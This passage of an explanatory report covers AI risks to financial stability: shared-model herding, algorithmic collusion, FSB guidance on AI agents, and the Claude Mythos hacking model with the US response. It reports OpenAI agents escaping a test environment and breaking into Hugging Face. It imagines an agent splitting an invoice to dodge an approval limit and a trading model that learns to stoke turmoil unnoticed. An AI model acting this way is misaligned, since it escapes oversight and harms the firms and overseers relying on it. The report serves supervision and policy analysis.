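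The objection to this oversight is that banks may become less careful. A bank's board could reasonably assume that a supplier overseen by the Bank of England is safe, and spend less on a backup. After a failure, the bank could blame the supplier, and the supplier could say that its overseers had raised no concern. Officials answer that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers under both the European and the British rules, but boards may still take less care despite this legal responsibility.

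The Google outage shows why the bank's own choices still matter. The failure affected one of three separate zones in Google's London region. Cloud companies divide regions into zones so that customers can keep running in one when another fails. Revolut may not have spread its systems across the zones, a problem that closer supervision of Google would not fix, or it may have done so and found that the backup did not work.

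Form3, a payments company, uses several cloud providers at once so that payments can continue if one fails. This costs more, and it works only if the alternatives are independent of each other. After the outage, Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks knew whether their backup supplier used the same Google systems as their main one. Patrikis made the same point about backup centres in 1998.

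European supervisors continue to press banks about their dependence on cloud providers. The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of that dependence and of what banks could do if a provider stopped working, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. If supervisors keep questioning banks about a supplier after it comes under direct oversight, banks have less reason to become complacent.

### AI developers

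By early December 2026 neither the EU nor Britain had designated a company that mainly develops AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Google also develops leading AI models, but the authorities designated its cloud business.

In April, Verena Ross, who then chaired ESMA, declined to say whether AI providers might join the list, according to CNA's *Europe's markets watchdog warns cyber threats are growing*. By December, officials were more open. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

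In Britain, the Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance. The committee welcomed the four July designations but said the government might also need to consider particular AI companies, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

For now, European authorities can influence AI developers mainly through the developers' customers. On 31 July 2026 the three European authorities set out how financial firms should manage the risks from frontier AI models. Their statement put no new legal duties on developers, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* predicted that banks would pass some of the demands on to developers through their contracts.

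The case for designating a developer depends on how many firms would be in trouble if its models stopped working. In the 2026 British survey, the three largest suppliers of direct connections to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported, a lower share than in cloud computing. Counting contracts may understate the dependence, because a bank that buys a customer service tool from a software company may have no contract with the developer whose model runs it. An authority would find that developer only if the bank had recorded its supplier's suppliers.

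## Banks' own use of AI: correlated models and autonomous agents

A bank that buys its AI from an outside developer has a problem if the service stops. It may also have a problem if the service works but hundreds of other firms act on the same advice. Firms with similar models might refuse the same borrowers, buy the same shares and sell them at the same time. This was the main worry about AI in finance until April 2026, when officials turned their attention to models that could find software flaws.

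### How much finance relies on AI

In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI, but only 2% of the uses made decisions without human involvement. Newer surveys show rapid growth in the use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with limited human involvement. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms said they were using agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots (TechCentral, 2026).

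The June 2026 draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that banks use AI widely to detect fraud, process documents and assess credit risk, but are more cautious about letting it make core financial decisions. One regional bank's models flagged over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022 at least three months before the borrowers fell behind. The FSB does not say how many healthy businesses the models also flagged, so this figure alone does not show how accurate they were.

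Lending and trading are the uses of AI that matter most for correlated behaviour. Large asset managers and firms that trade by computer have used older kinds of machine learning for years. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI (which produces text or images) trading entirely on its own.

### Five funds and one model

Suppose five funds each own $5 billion of the same shares. Each uses a model to flag alarming news headlines, and sells $1 billion of the shares when the model flags one. The models are good, but each wrongly flags one harmless headline in ten. Every $1 billion of sales lowers the share price by 2%.

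If five funds use unrelated models that each misread one headline in ten, the chance that all five misread the same headline is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That chance rises to one in ten if they all use the same model.

| Funds that sell by mistake | Fall in price | Chance with five unrelated models | Chance with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59% | 90% |
| One | 2% | 33% | 0% |
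| Two | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Three or four | 6% or 8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Five | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |

In both cases, the average fall is 1% and each fund makes a mistake on one headline in ten. A supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would see no difference. The market with one model is calmer than the other on most days, which could persuade everyone that the model is safe.

Borrowing makes the bad days worse. Suppose each fund borrowed $4 billion of its $5 billion, and its lender does not let the shares exceed 5.5 times the fund's own money. A fund that sells $1 billion of shares at the old price and uses the money to repay debt has $4 billion of shares and $3 billion of debt left. After a 10% fall the shares are worth $3.6 billion, which is six times the fund's remaining $0.6 billion of its own money. It has to sell another $0.3 billion to get back under the limit. If all five funds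 do this, the price falls by another 3%, which puts them over the limit again. If the models are unrelated and only one fund sells, the price falls by 2%, all five funds stay within their limits and the selling stops.

The same thing can happen in lending. A business that one bank wrongly turns down can normally try another, which may notice the mistake. But if both banks buy their credit scores from the same company, the second will turn the business down too.

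Correlated models can cause losses even without AI. In August 2007, several American hedge funds that picked shares with similar statistical models lost heavily within days, while the overall market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had sold quickly and pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held. AI could make such episodes more common if firms that used to build their own models now rent one of the same few.

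### What the FSB and the Bank of England made of it

The FSB first examined the question in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). It reasoned that if traders who used machine learning did better than others, more would adopt similar strategies, and this could amplify a shock. It had seen no evidence of this.

By November 2024 the FSB counted market correlations among the four AI-related weaknesses most likely to increase systemic risk. The others were dependence on a few suppliers, cyber attacks, and poor models or data, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The FSB also admitted that authorities had too little data on who was using AI for what. Without it, a supervisor cannot tell whether the five funds are all using the same model.

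In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for systemic risk in Britain, published *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. The paper covered the use of AI in banks' and insurers' decisions and in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit, as they had before the 2008 crisis. It also warned that firms using AI in markets might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis.

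The committee also raised a possibility that does not depend on shared models. In future, a more autonomous trading model rewarded for profit might learn that it earns more when markets are in turmoil, and act in ways that make turmoil more likely. It could do this without being told to, and its owner might not notice.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tests whether language models herd when they trade. The models played a game that other researchers had earlier tried on financial professionals in London. Players take turns trading a share that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each player sees the price, what earlier players did, and a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

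The price starts at 50. If the first player buys, the others can infer that the player's hint was good, and the price rises to 70. Suppose the second player then gets a bad hint. One good hint and one bad hint cancel out, so the share is worth 50 to this player, who should sell at 70 rather than copy the first player and buy. In this version of the game, a rational player always follows the private hint, because the price already reflects what the earlier trades revealed.

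The professionals had made the rational choice about half the time. The language models did so 61% to 97% of the time and relied much less on what others had done. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles that grow because people copy each other.

However, in another version of the game, the price adjusts more slowly to earlier trades, and copying can be profitable. When the researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they copied when it was profitable. A trading firm would probably give its models much the same instruction.

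The result is reassuring about copying, but the funds in the example above sold together because they all used the same model to interpret the same headline, not because they copied each other. Every player in the experiment received a separate hint, which firms would not have if they fed the same news to the same model. The game also had no borrowing, and so no forced sales.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

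Algorithms can also end up acting together by learning from each other's behaviour, as Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025).

A trader who knows that a share is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but buying pushes the price up and reduces the profit. Two such traders would make the most money in total if both bought modestly. Normally, though, each is tempted to buy more than the other, and their competition moves the price towards what the share is worth.

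Dou, Goldstein and Ji put algorithms in the place of these traders in a simulated market. Each algorithm tried orders of different sizes, recorded the profit and gradually came to favour the sizes that had paid. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome on a scale from competition to a perfect cartel:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

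If competing traders would earn 100, for example, and a cartel 120, then algorithms that earn 114 score 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. The simulated algorithms consistently earned more than competing traders would have. They got there in two ways:

- Where there was little random trading by others, a large order showed up in the price. The algorithms learned to trade modestly as long as the price behaved, and to trade aggressively for a while if it jumped. An algorithm that broke ranks was therefore worse off, as a member of a human cartel would be.
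- Where there was a lot of random trading, luck did the work. An algorithm that tried a large order and happened to lose money tended to give up large orders for good, even if they were profitable on average. All the algorithms shared this flaw, so all of them became too cautious.

In both cases prices contained less information and the market became less liquid. This is hard to address under competition law, which generally depends on finding an agreement between the parties, and there was none.

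The simulation is much simpler than a real exchange. The algorithms learned over an enormous number of rounds, against the same opponents and under fixed rules. Real traders come and go, and an outsider could profit by trading more aggressively than the rest. Some evidence of the effect comes from outside finance. In German areas with two competing petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose after both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. Like the algorithms, these stations face the same rival every day. The closest match in finance is probably a market with few dealers, such as that for a rarely traded bond. The direct harm there would be worse prices for investors. The less direct risk, to financial stability, is that a less liquid market copes worse with a sudden rush of sellers.

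### The FSB's twelve practices

While researchers studied markets, the FSB wrote advice for individual firms. It published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final text on 15 October. The draft had twelve practices:

1. The board and senior managers decide how AI fits the firm's strategy and how much risk to accept.
2. The firm makes clear who is responsible for what.
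3. It brings AI into its ordinary risk management and keeps a record of each use.
4. It adapts its controls as the technology changes.
5. It assesses how important and how risky each use is, at the start and again later.
6. It chooses a model that suits the task and the risk.
7. It makes sure its data are accurate, complete and secure.
8. It prefers models whose results it can explain, or adds other safeguards.
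9. It tests each use before launch and monitors it afterwards.
10. It arranges suitable human oversight.
11. It manages cyber risks, including attacks on the AI itself.
12. It manages the risks of buying AI from others.

The FSB calls these practices a menu and does not intend them as an international standard, though it has "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them. Smaller firms and less risky uses need only the practices that are relevant to them. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not write the practices to deal with frontier AI models, although some of the practices would help.

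Much of the list would suit any complicated software, but the details are more specific. Under the fifth practice, for example, a firm has to judge importance and risk separately, because an agent that does a trivial job may have access to sensitive customer records. Under the ninth, the FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, and that its training data did not resemble the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

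The twelfth practice is the hardest for firms to follow, because they often cannot see inside the models they buy. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large financial firms, said that more than half of the firms in its 2026 survey could not check outside models as thoroughly as their own. Suppliers also add AI to existing products without telling their customers. The draft suggested that a firm might continue a service by hand if its AI supplier failed. The IIF called this unrealistic for large-scale automation, since firms do not keep spare staff.

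The practices do little about correlation. The draft mentions herding in only one item on its list of supplier risks, and its remedy is for each firm to monitor its own dependence on suppliers. All five funds in the example could follow every practice and still sell together. The draft also advises firms to compare a model's results with those of a different kind of model. This might catch some shared mistakes, but only if firms choose different comparison models from one another.

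GFMA (2026), a group of trade associations for banks and securities dealers, similarly told the FSB that dependence on a few AI companies was a system-wide problem that individual firms could not be expected to manage. It described the practices as a foundation for later work on whether models might fail together in a crisis. Firms have an interest in passing this problem to someone else, but the argument is sound, because a fund cannot know which model its competitors use and only an authority can require them all to disclose it.

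### Agents and human approval

AI agents create a risk even when no other firm uses the same model. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and it may have access to payment systems, databases and other agents. The FSB warned that such mistakes could happen very quickly and be difficult or impossible to reverse.

Having a person approve every step is rarely practical. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours, or more than 12 people working eight-hour days. If the firm can pick out the riskiest 2%, one person can check those 40 decisions in two hours, though much then depends on how well the firm chooses what to check.

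The June draft suggested several ways to limit agents:

- Give each agent its own identity, and only the access it needs for its task.
- List the actions that it must never take, and those that need a person's approval.
- Require approval, or two approvals, for payments above a certain value, and keep agents from using payment systems directly.
- Record the main steps an agent takes and the tools it uses.
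- Have staff try to make it break its limits before and after launch.
- Keep a way to stop it, or to hand its work back to people.

It also told firms to check the people who review agents' proposals, because a reviewer's approval is probably worthless if they approve everything.

In one of the FSB's examples, a large bank has an agent that looks for new types of fraud and drafts rules to block them. Analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though other changes may have contributed. Human approval is manageable at this scale because analysts review the rules rather than the millions of payments they apply to.

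GFMA and the IIF, both trade bodies, objected to the emphasis on human oversight. GFMA did not want human oversight for every use, since automatic checks may work better for low-risk ones. The IIF proposed renaming the tenth practice "human accountability and effective oversight". In its survey, 81% of firms already used AI to help govern their AI models. The FSB had accepted in its draft that AI might do some of the monitoring. An AI checker can handle the volume of monitoring, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may miss the same mistakes.

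The final text was instead stricter about risky uses. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of the comments it had received, firms' growing interest in agents and their particular risks. Officials had also become more worried since July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The FSB now says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the amount of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. This leaves firms free to use lighter checks on minor tasks, which is much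 of what the trade bodies wanted.

A trigger can fail if it is worded too narrowly. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay invoices of up to $10,000 without approval and tells it to clear the day's invoices by evening. If a $50,000 invoice arrives, the agent could split it into five payments, each within the limit. A second trigger, on the total paid to one supplier in a day, would catch this.

The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that, as firms used more agents, they could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some appeal because banks already know how to give a new employee limited access, a supervisor and a spending limit, but it could mislead managers about how agents fail. An agent told to clear the invoices might split a bill to avoid a limit, which a clerk would probably know is forbidden even if nobody had said so. And 100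 copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the same day, which is less likely with 100 different clerks.

The final text says instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm may therefore have to reassess an agent soon after approving it.

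### The Treasury Committee's call for stress tests

In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, called for direct oversight of the main suppliers and for the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and who at a firm is responsible when AI causes harm.

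The committee also asked the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI, to prepare firms for a market shock that AI had caused or made worse. The Bank already had a suitable method. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it presented about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms with a hypothetical severe market shock and asked what each would buy and sell. It added up the answers, worked out how the combined sales would affect prices, and asked the firms to respond again. By combining firms' responses, this method would reveal the five funds' problem, which inspections of single firms cannot.

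An AI version would be harder to run. A fund manager can say what they would do if prices fell by 10%, but a firm may not know what its model would do in conditions the model has never encountered. The firm would have to run the model on invented news and prices, and the result might change the next time the model is updated. The Bank would also need to know which firms use the same model for the same purpose.

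The Bank first responded that it had already taken active steps to assess the risks from AI and would consider the recommendations. In a letter of 1 April 2026, the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority listed their current work on AI. Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round Up* (2026) mentions the 2026 survey of firms' use of AI, a forthcoming report from a consortium of regulators and industry, round tables, and work with international bodies on the FSB's practices. The survey addresses part of the committee's criticism, because a stress test needs data on which firms use which models.

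The Bank and the FCA do not appear to have run an AI stress test by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is a library of scenarios that British firms and authorities maintain together for firms to use in their own tests. According to the FSB, the library's 2026 edition was the first to include AI. In one scenario, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, creates false staff accounts and uses them to steal data and make unauthorised payments. This helps a firm prepare for an intruder, but it doesn't test what happens when its competitors' models all start selling.

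## The United States in 2026: the 7 April meeting on Claude Mythos and what followed

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. The same day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the country's largest banks to a meeting to warn them about the model.

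### What Mythos could do

A hacker who wants to use a software flaw has to find it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic reported that Mythos could do both for every major operating system and web browser, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently.

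One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another exploit let a hacker's website read data from a different site, such as the victim's bank, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

These were the developer's own results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Some were puzzles that required a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In a harder test, the model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's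 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed them all.

Mythos failed a second simulation, an attack on a power plant's control system. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the simulated attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the one on the power plant in 3 of 10.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than a large bank's. Nobody was defending them, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. This still matters to banks, because a small supplier with access to a bank's network may be much like the simulated company.

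### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners. A few dozen other organisations that build or run important software also got access.

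Starting with software companies made sense because most banks use the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services. A Windows patch from Microsoft benefits every bank that installs it. But Microsoft cannot repair a program that a bank wrote for itself 20 years ago. To search that code for flaws, the bank needs access to the model or to one nearly as good.

Mythos also found flaws much faster than people repaired them. By mid-April it had found thousands of serious flaws, and software makers had fixed fewer than 1%. The total later passed 10,000, according to Crisanto and colleagues. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The New York Stock Exchange and SWIFT now had access.

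The project could only give defenders extra time. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If so, an attacker could have had a freely available equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Some critics accused Anthropic of spreading fear to draw attention to its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026, against 30 and 10 for its rival OpenAI. This is weak evidence for the accusation, because a company withholding a model over software vulnerabilities will write about them more anyway.

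The technical objections are stronger. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April and no catastrophe followed, although in one comparison by the AI Security Institute it solved slightly more of the expert puzzles than Mythos (71.4% against 68.6%). The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos, along with four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

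In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI said the two models had looked equal elsewhere because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos and some tests were too easy to separate them.

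A newer test called ExploitGym showed a clearer gap. Models must write a working exploit for each of 898 known flaws in real software. Mythos produced 157, GPT-5.5 produced 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15. The test's makers think that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so these figures understate the models' success. If 65% can, Mythos succeeded with about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

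Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws made public across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. Mythos did raise fewer false alarms, which saved engineers time.

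Anthropic's warning is therefore well supported on exploiting flaws, but less so on finding them. The sceptics' evidence offers banks little reassurance. If cheaper models could already find many of the flaws, withholding Mythos protected banks less than its announcement implied, and banks still needed to patch faster.

### What happened on 7 April

Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at Treasury headquarters at short notice. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the biggest lenders. The bank chiefs who attended were Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank already in Project Glasswing, could not attend.

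Only an outline of what the two officials said is public. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg it was meant to ensure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Neither account mentions a deadline, a required step or a penalty.

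Anthropic had briefed senior officials before it announced the model. It was fighting the government in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the meeting as a sign that the warning was about systemic risk and unrelated to that dispute.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve published no account of the meeting. On the same day, the Treasury also hosted a roundtable on how AI could make financial firms more productive. The roundtable was part of a series with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of American agencies that looks for systemic risk. The Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), which summarizes the roundtable, does not mention Mythos.

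Starting with the largest banks was reasonable because they send much of the money on Fedwire. But smaller banks usually have smaller security teams, and their networks are probably more like the ones that Mythos took over in tests. The known guest list also included no payment system operators or software suppliers.

### Whether such meetings need rules

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argued that regulators should not give such warnings without a written procedure. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the journal's blog, he proposed that the Treasury, the bank regulators and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issue joint guidance with four parts:

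- Triggers: a credible assessment that a model is much better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it works on software banks use, and a judgement that ordinary supervision is not enough. The agencies could still call a meeting in other cases.
- Attendance: the chief executives of the systemically important banks and other firms the council has designated, and of major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies choose.
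- Record: a confidential written summary for everyone who attended.
- Follow-up: each firm gives the summary to its board's risk committee and documents what it did in response.

Shah's main reason is legal. If one of these banks suffers a serious attack, shareholders may say that its board ignored a warning from the two most senior financial officials in the country, or that the bank should have told investors about the warning. Without a record, neither side could easily show what the warning was. Shah adds that the Federal Trade Commission might call the bank's security unreasonable given the warning. This point is weaker, because the law exempts banks from the commission's authority and leaves them to their own regulators.

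The case for confidentiality is that lawyers can demand written records in court, that a summary may come to be treated as a precedent, and that regulators want freedom to adapt. Bankers may also admit fewer weaknesses if someone is taking notes, and a record could help an attacker. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) reports that on 16 July the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators agreed on extra protection for sensitive papers, including reading them at the bank instead of copying them to government computers. Such papers may include network diagrams and detailed results of test attacks, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026).

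These reasons justify keeping technical details out of a summary, but not withholding a summary altogether. One page on what the officials said and what they wanted banks to do would not help hackers or reveal what the bankers said. It would also have helped JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive missed the meeting. Lawyers offered guidance instead. Eight days later, Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to patch faster, check their suppliers, limit access to their systems and improve their detection of intruders, and admitted that none of this was new. The advice was sensible, but nobody outside the meeting could tell whether Bessent and Powell had asked for the same things.

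A confidential summary would help less with the legal problem than Shah suggests. American regulators treat confidential supervisory documents as their own property, so a bank generally needs permission to use one in court. The summary would be more useful as an instruction to the bank than as evidence in its defence.

The triggers would add little. On the day of the meeting, most of the public evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic. If a "credible" assessment has to be independent, the officials would have had to wait for one or make an exception. Because the agencies could make exceptions whenever they liked, the triggers would give banks only a rough idea of what sort of threat to expect.

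Fixed attendance rules could do more good, but Shah's list includes energy and healthcare organisations, over which financial regulators have no authority, and omits the software suppliers that would have to write the patches. Requiring chief executives to attend would also make urgent meetings harder to arrange, as Dimon's absence shows.

Officials could also confirm that a meeting took place and say what it was about. Canada's finance ministry did so on 10 April, when it and the Bank of Canada met bank executives about cybersecurity and Mythos. In the United States, Hassett was the first to do so, in a television interview.

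### Roundtables and lighter guidance

On 21 April, senators raised the meeting at the confirmation hearing of Kevin Warsh, the president's nominee to succeed Powell. Warsh said that the Federal Reserve needed to be "on the front end" of such risks, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026), but proposed nothing specific.

The council's next roundtable, on 27 April, covered cybersecurity and was broader than the private meeting, with asset managers, insurers, technology firms and market infrastructure operators as well as banks. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, confirmed in her speech that Bessent and Powell had called in the largest banks to discuss Mythos. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, called that kind of discussion "extremely beneficial" and said that banks of all sizes were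 worried about access to the model. She promised regular communication about new risks but announced no new duty for banks.

Much of the speech was about removing obstacles to AI. On 17 April, ten days after the warning about Mythos, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators had revised their guidance on the models banks use, so that it no longer applied to generative AI or AI agents. Bowman said supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its purpose, and other risk management practices would cover these tools. She also wanted supervisors to focus on the problems that cause banks to fail.

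These changes did not loosen the rules on cybersecurity, and clearer guidance may help banks adopt AI for defence. But examiners told to concentrate on serious financial risks might spend less time on slow patching, because it rarely looks like something that will make a bank fail until an attacker uses an unpatched flaw.

At the roundtables, firms mostly told regulators what they wanted. According to the U.S. Treasury, on 27 April they asked for the same incident reporting rules at every agency, more clarity about which incidents to report, and no punishment for reporting promptly. On 19 May, at a fourth roundtable, they said they were unsure how the rules applied to AI tools for cybersecurity, and suggested working with the government on access to AI for smaller firms. The stated topic of that roundtable was financial stability, but the Treasury's summary deals mostly with growth, jobs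 and competition between countries.

In July the council heard a private briefing on the four roundtables, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The roundtables were meant to produce policy recommendations on barriers to innovation and to help the council monitor risks.

### The executive order and the export directive

Bessent had meanwhile become one of the main figures in American AI policy. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had warned him that advanced models might threaten Fedwire and the Federal Reserve's other payment systems. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion a day. A few private systems could take some, but not all, of these payments. Banks had been working on alternatives with the Treasury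 and the Federal Reserve for years.

Mueller credits Bessent with moving the administration away from a hands-off approach. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary government review of advanced models, though developers still did not need a licence to release one. It also directed the Treasury Secretary to create a clearing house for software flaws and widened access to the government's cybersecurity tools for operators of critical infrastructure, including banks.

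The government took a much harder line ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against hacking. It also offered selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Officials became concerned that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to search for flaws. On 12 June an export directive led Anthropic to cut off foreign users from both models.

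The Commerce Secretary later let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks and government agencies, use Mythos 5. This exception suggests that Americans had lost access too. On 26 June, Mueller described talks on how to bring both models back online. The government lifted the restriction on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard aimed at the problem.

For 19 days, organisations abroad that had begun to use these models for defence could not use them. A bank that relies on a model to find its flaws is exposed to outages, just like a bank that relies on one cloud company, except that a government can also cause the outage, as it did here. The department in charge of trade issued the order. Financial regulators had no announced part in it, although Bessent's department was responsible for coordinating defence against the same flaws.

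### Gold Eagle

The clearing house, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. The Treasury housed it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and it was already operating when officials announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It uses frontier AI models to help find flaws, verify them, decide which are most urgent and distribute patches.

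A central clearing house is useful because many organisations now search the same software for flaws. If 50 firms each ran an AI model on a free program they all use, its three volunteer maintainers might receive 50 differently worded reports of the same flaw and have to read them all before starting the repair. A clearing house could send them one confirmed report and leave the firms free to search other software. Reducing duplicate scanning is one of Gold Eagle's official aims, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

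The Gold Eagle clearing house relies on the government's existing powers and resources, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), thought the initiative mattered to companies throughout the economy but left them with important questions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says the initiative brought banks practical help without new prescriptive rules.

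The clearing house cannot install a patch at a bank. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2025 organisations across all industries fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA considered critical, down from 38% the year before. If installation is the slowest step, finding more flaws will mainly add to the backlog of unrepaired ones. The time between the discovery of a flaw and its repair at banks would therefore be a much better measure of Gold Eagle's success than the number of flaws found.

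Storing reports of unrepaired flaws in one place also creates a tempting target. In late November an intruder got into some systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, another part of the Treasury. The bureau took some of them offline. There is no sign that the breach affected Gold Eagle, but it shows that intruders can get into the Treasury's own computers.

### The position in December 2026

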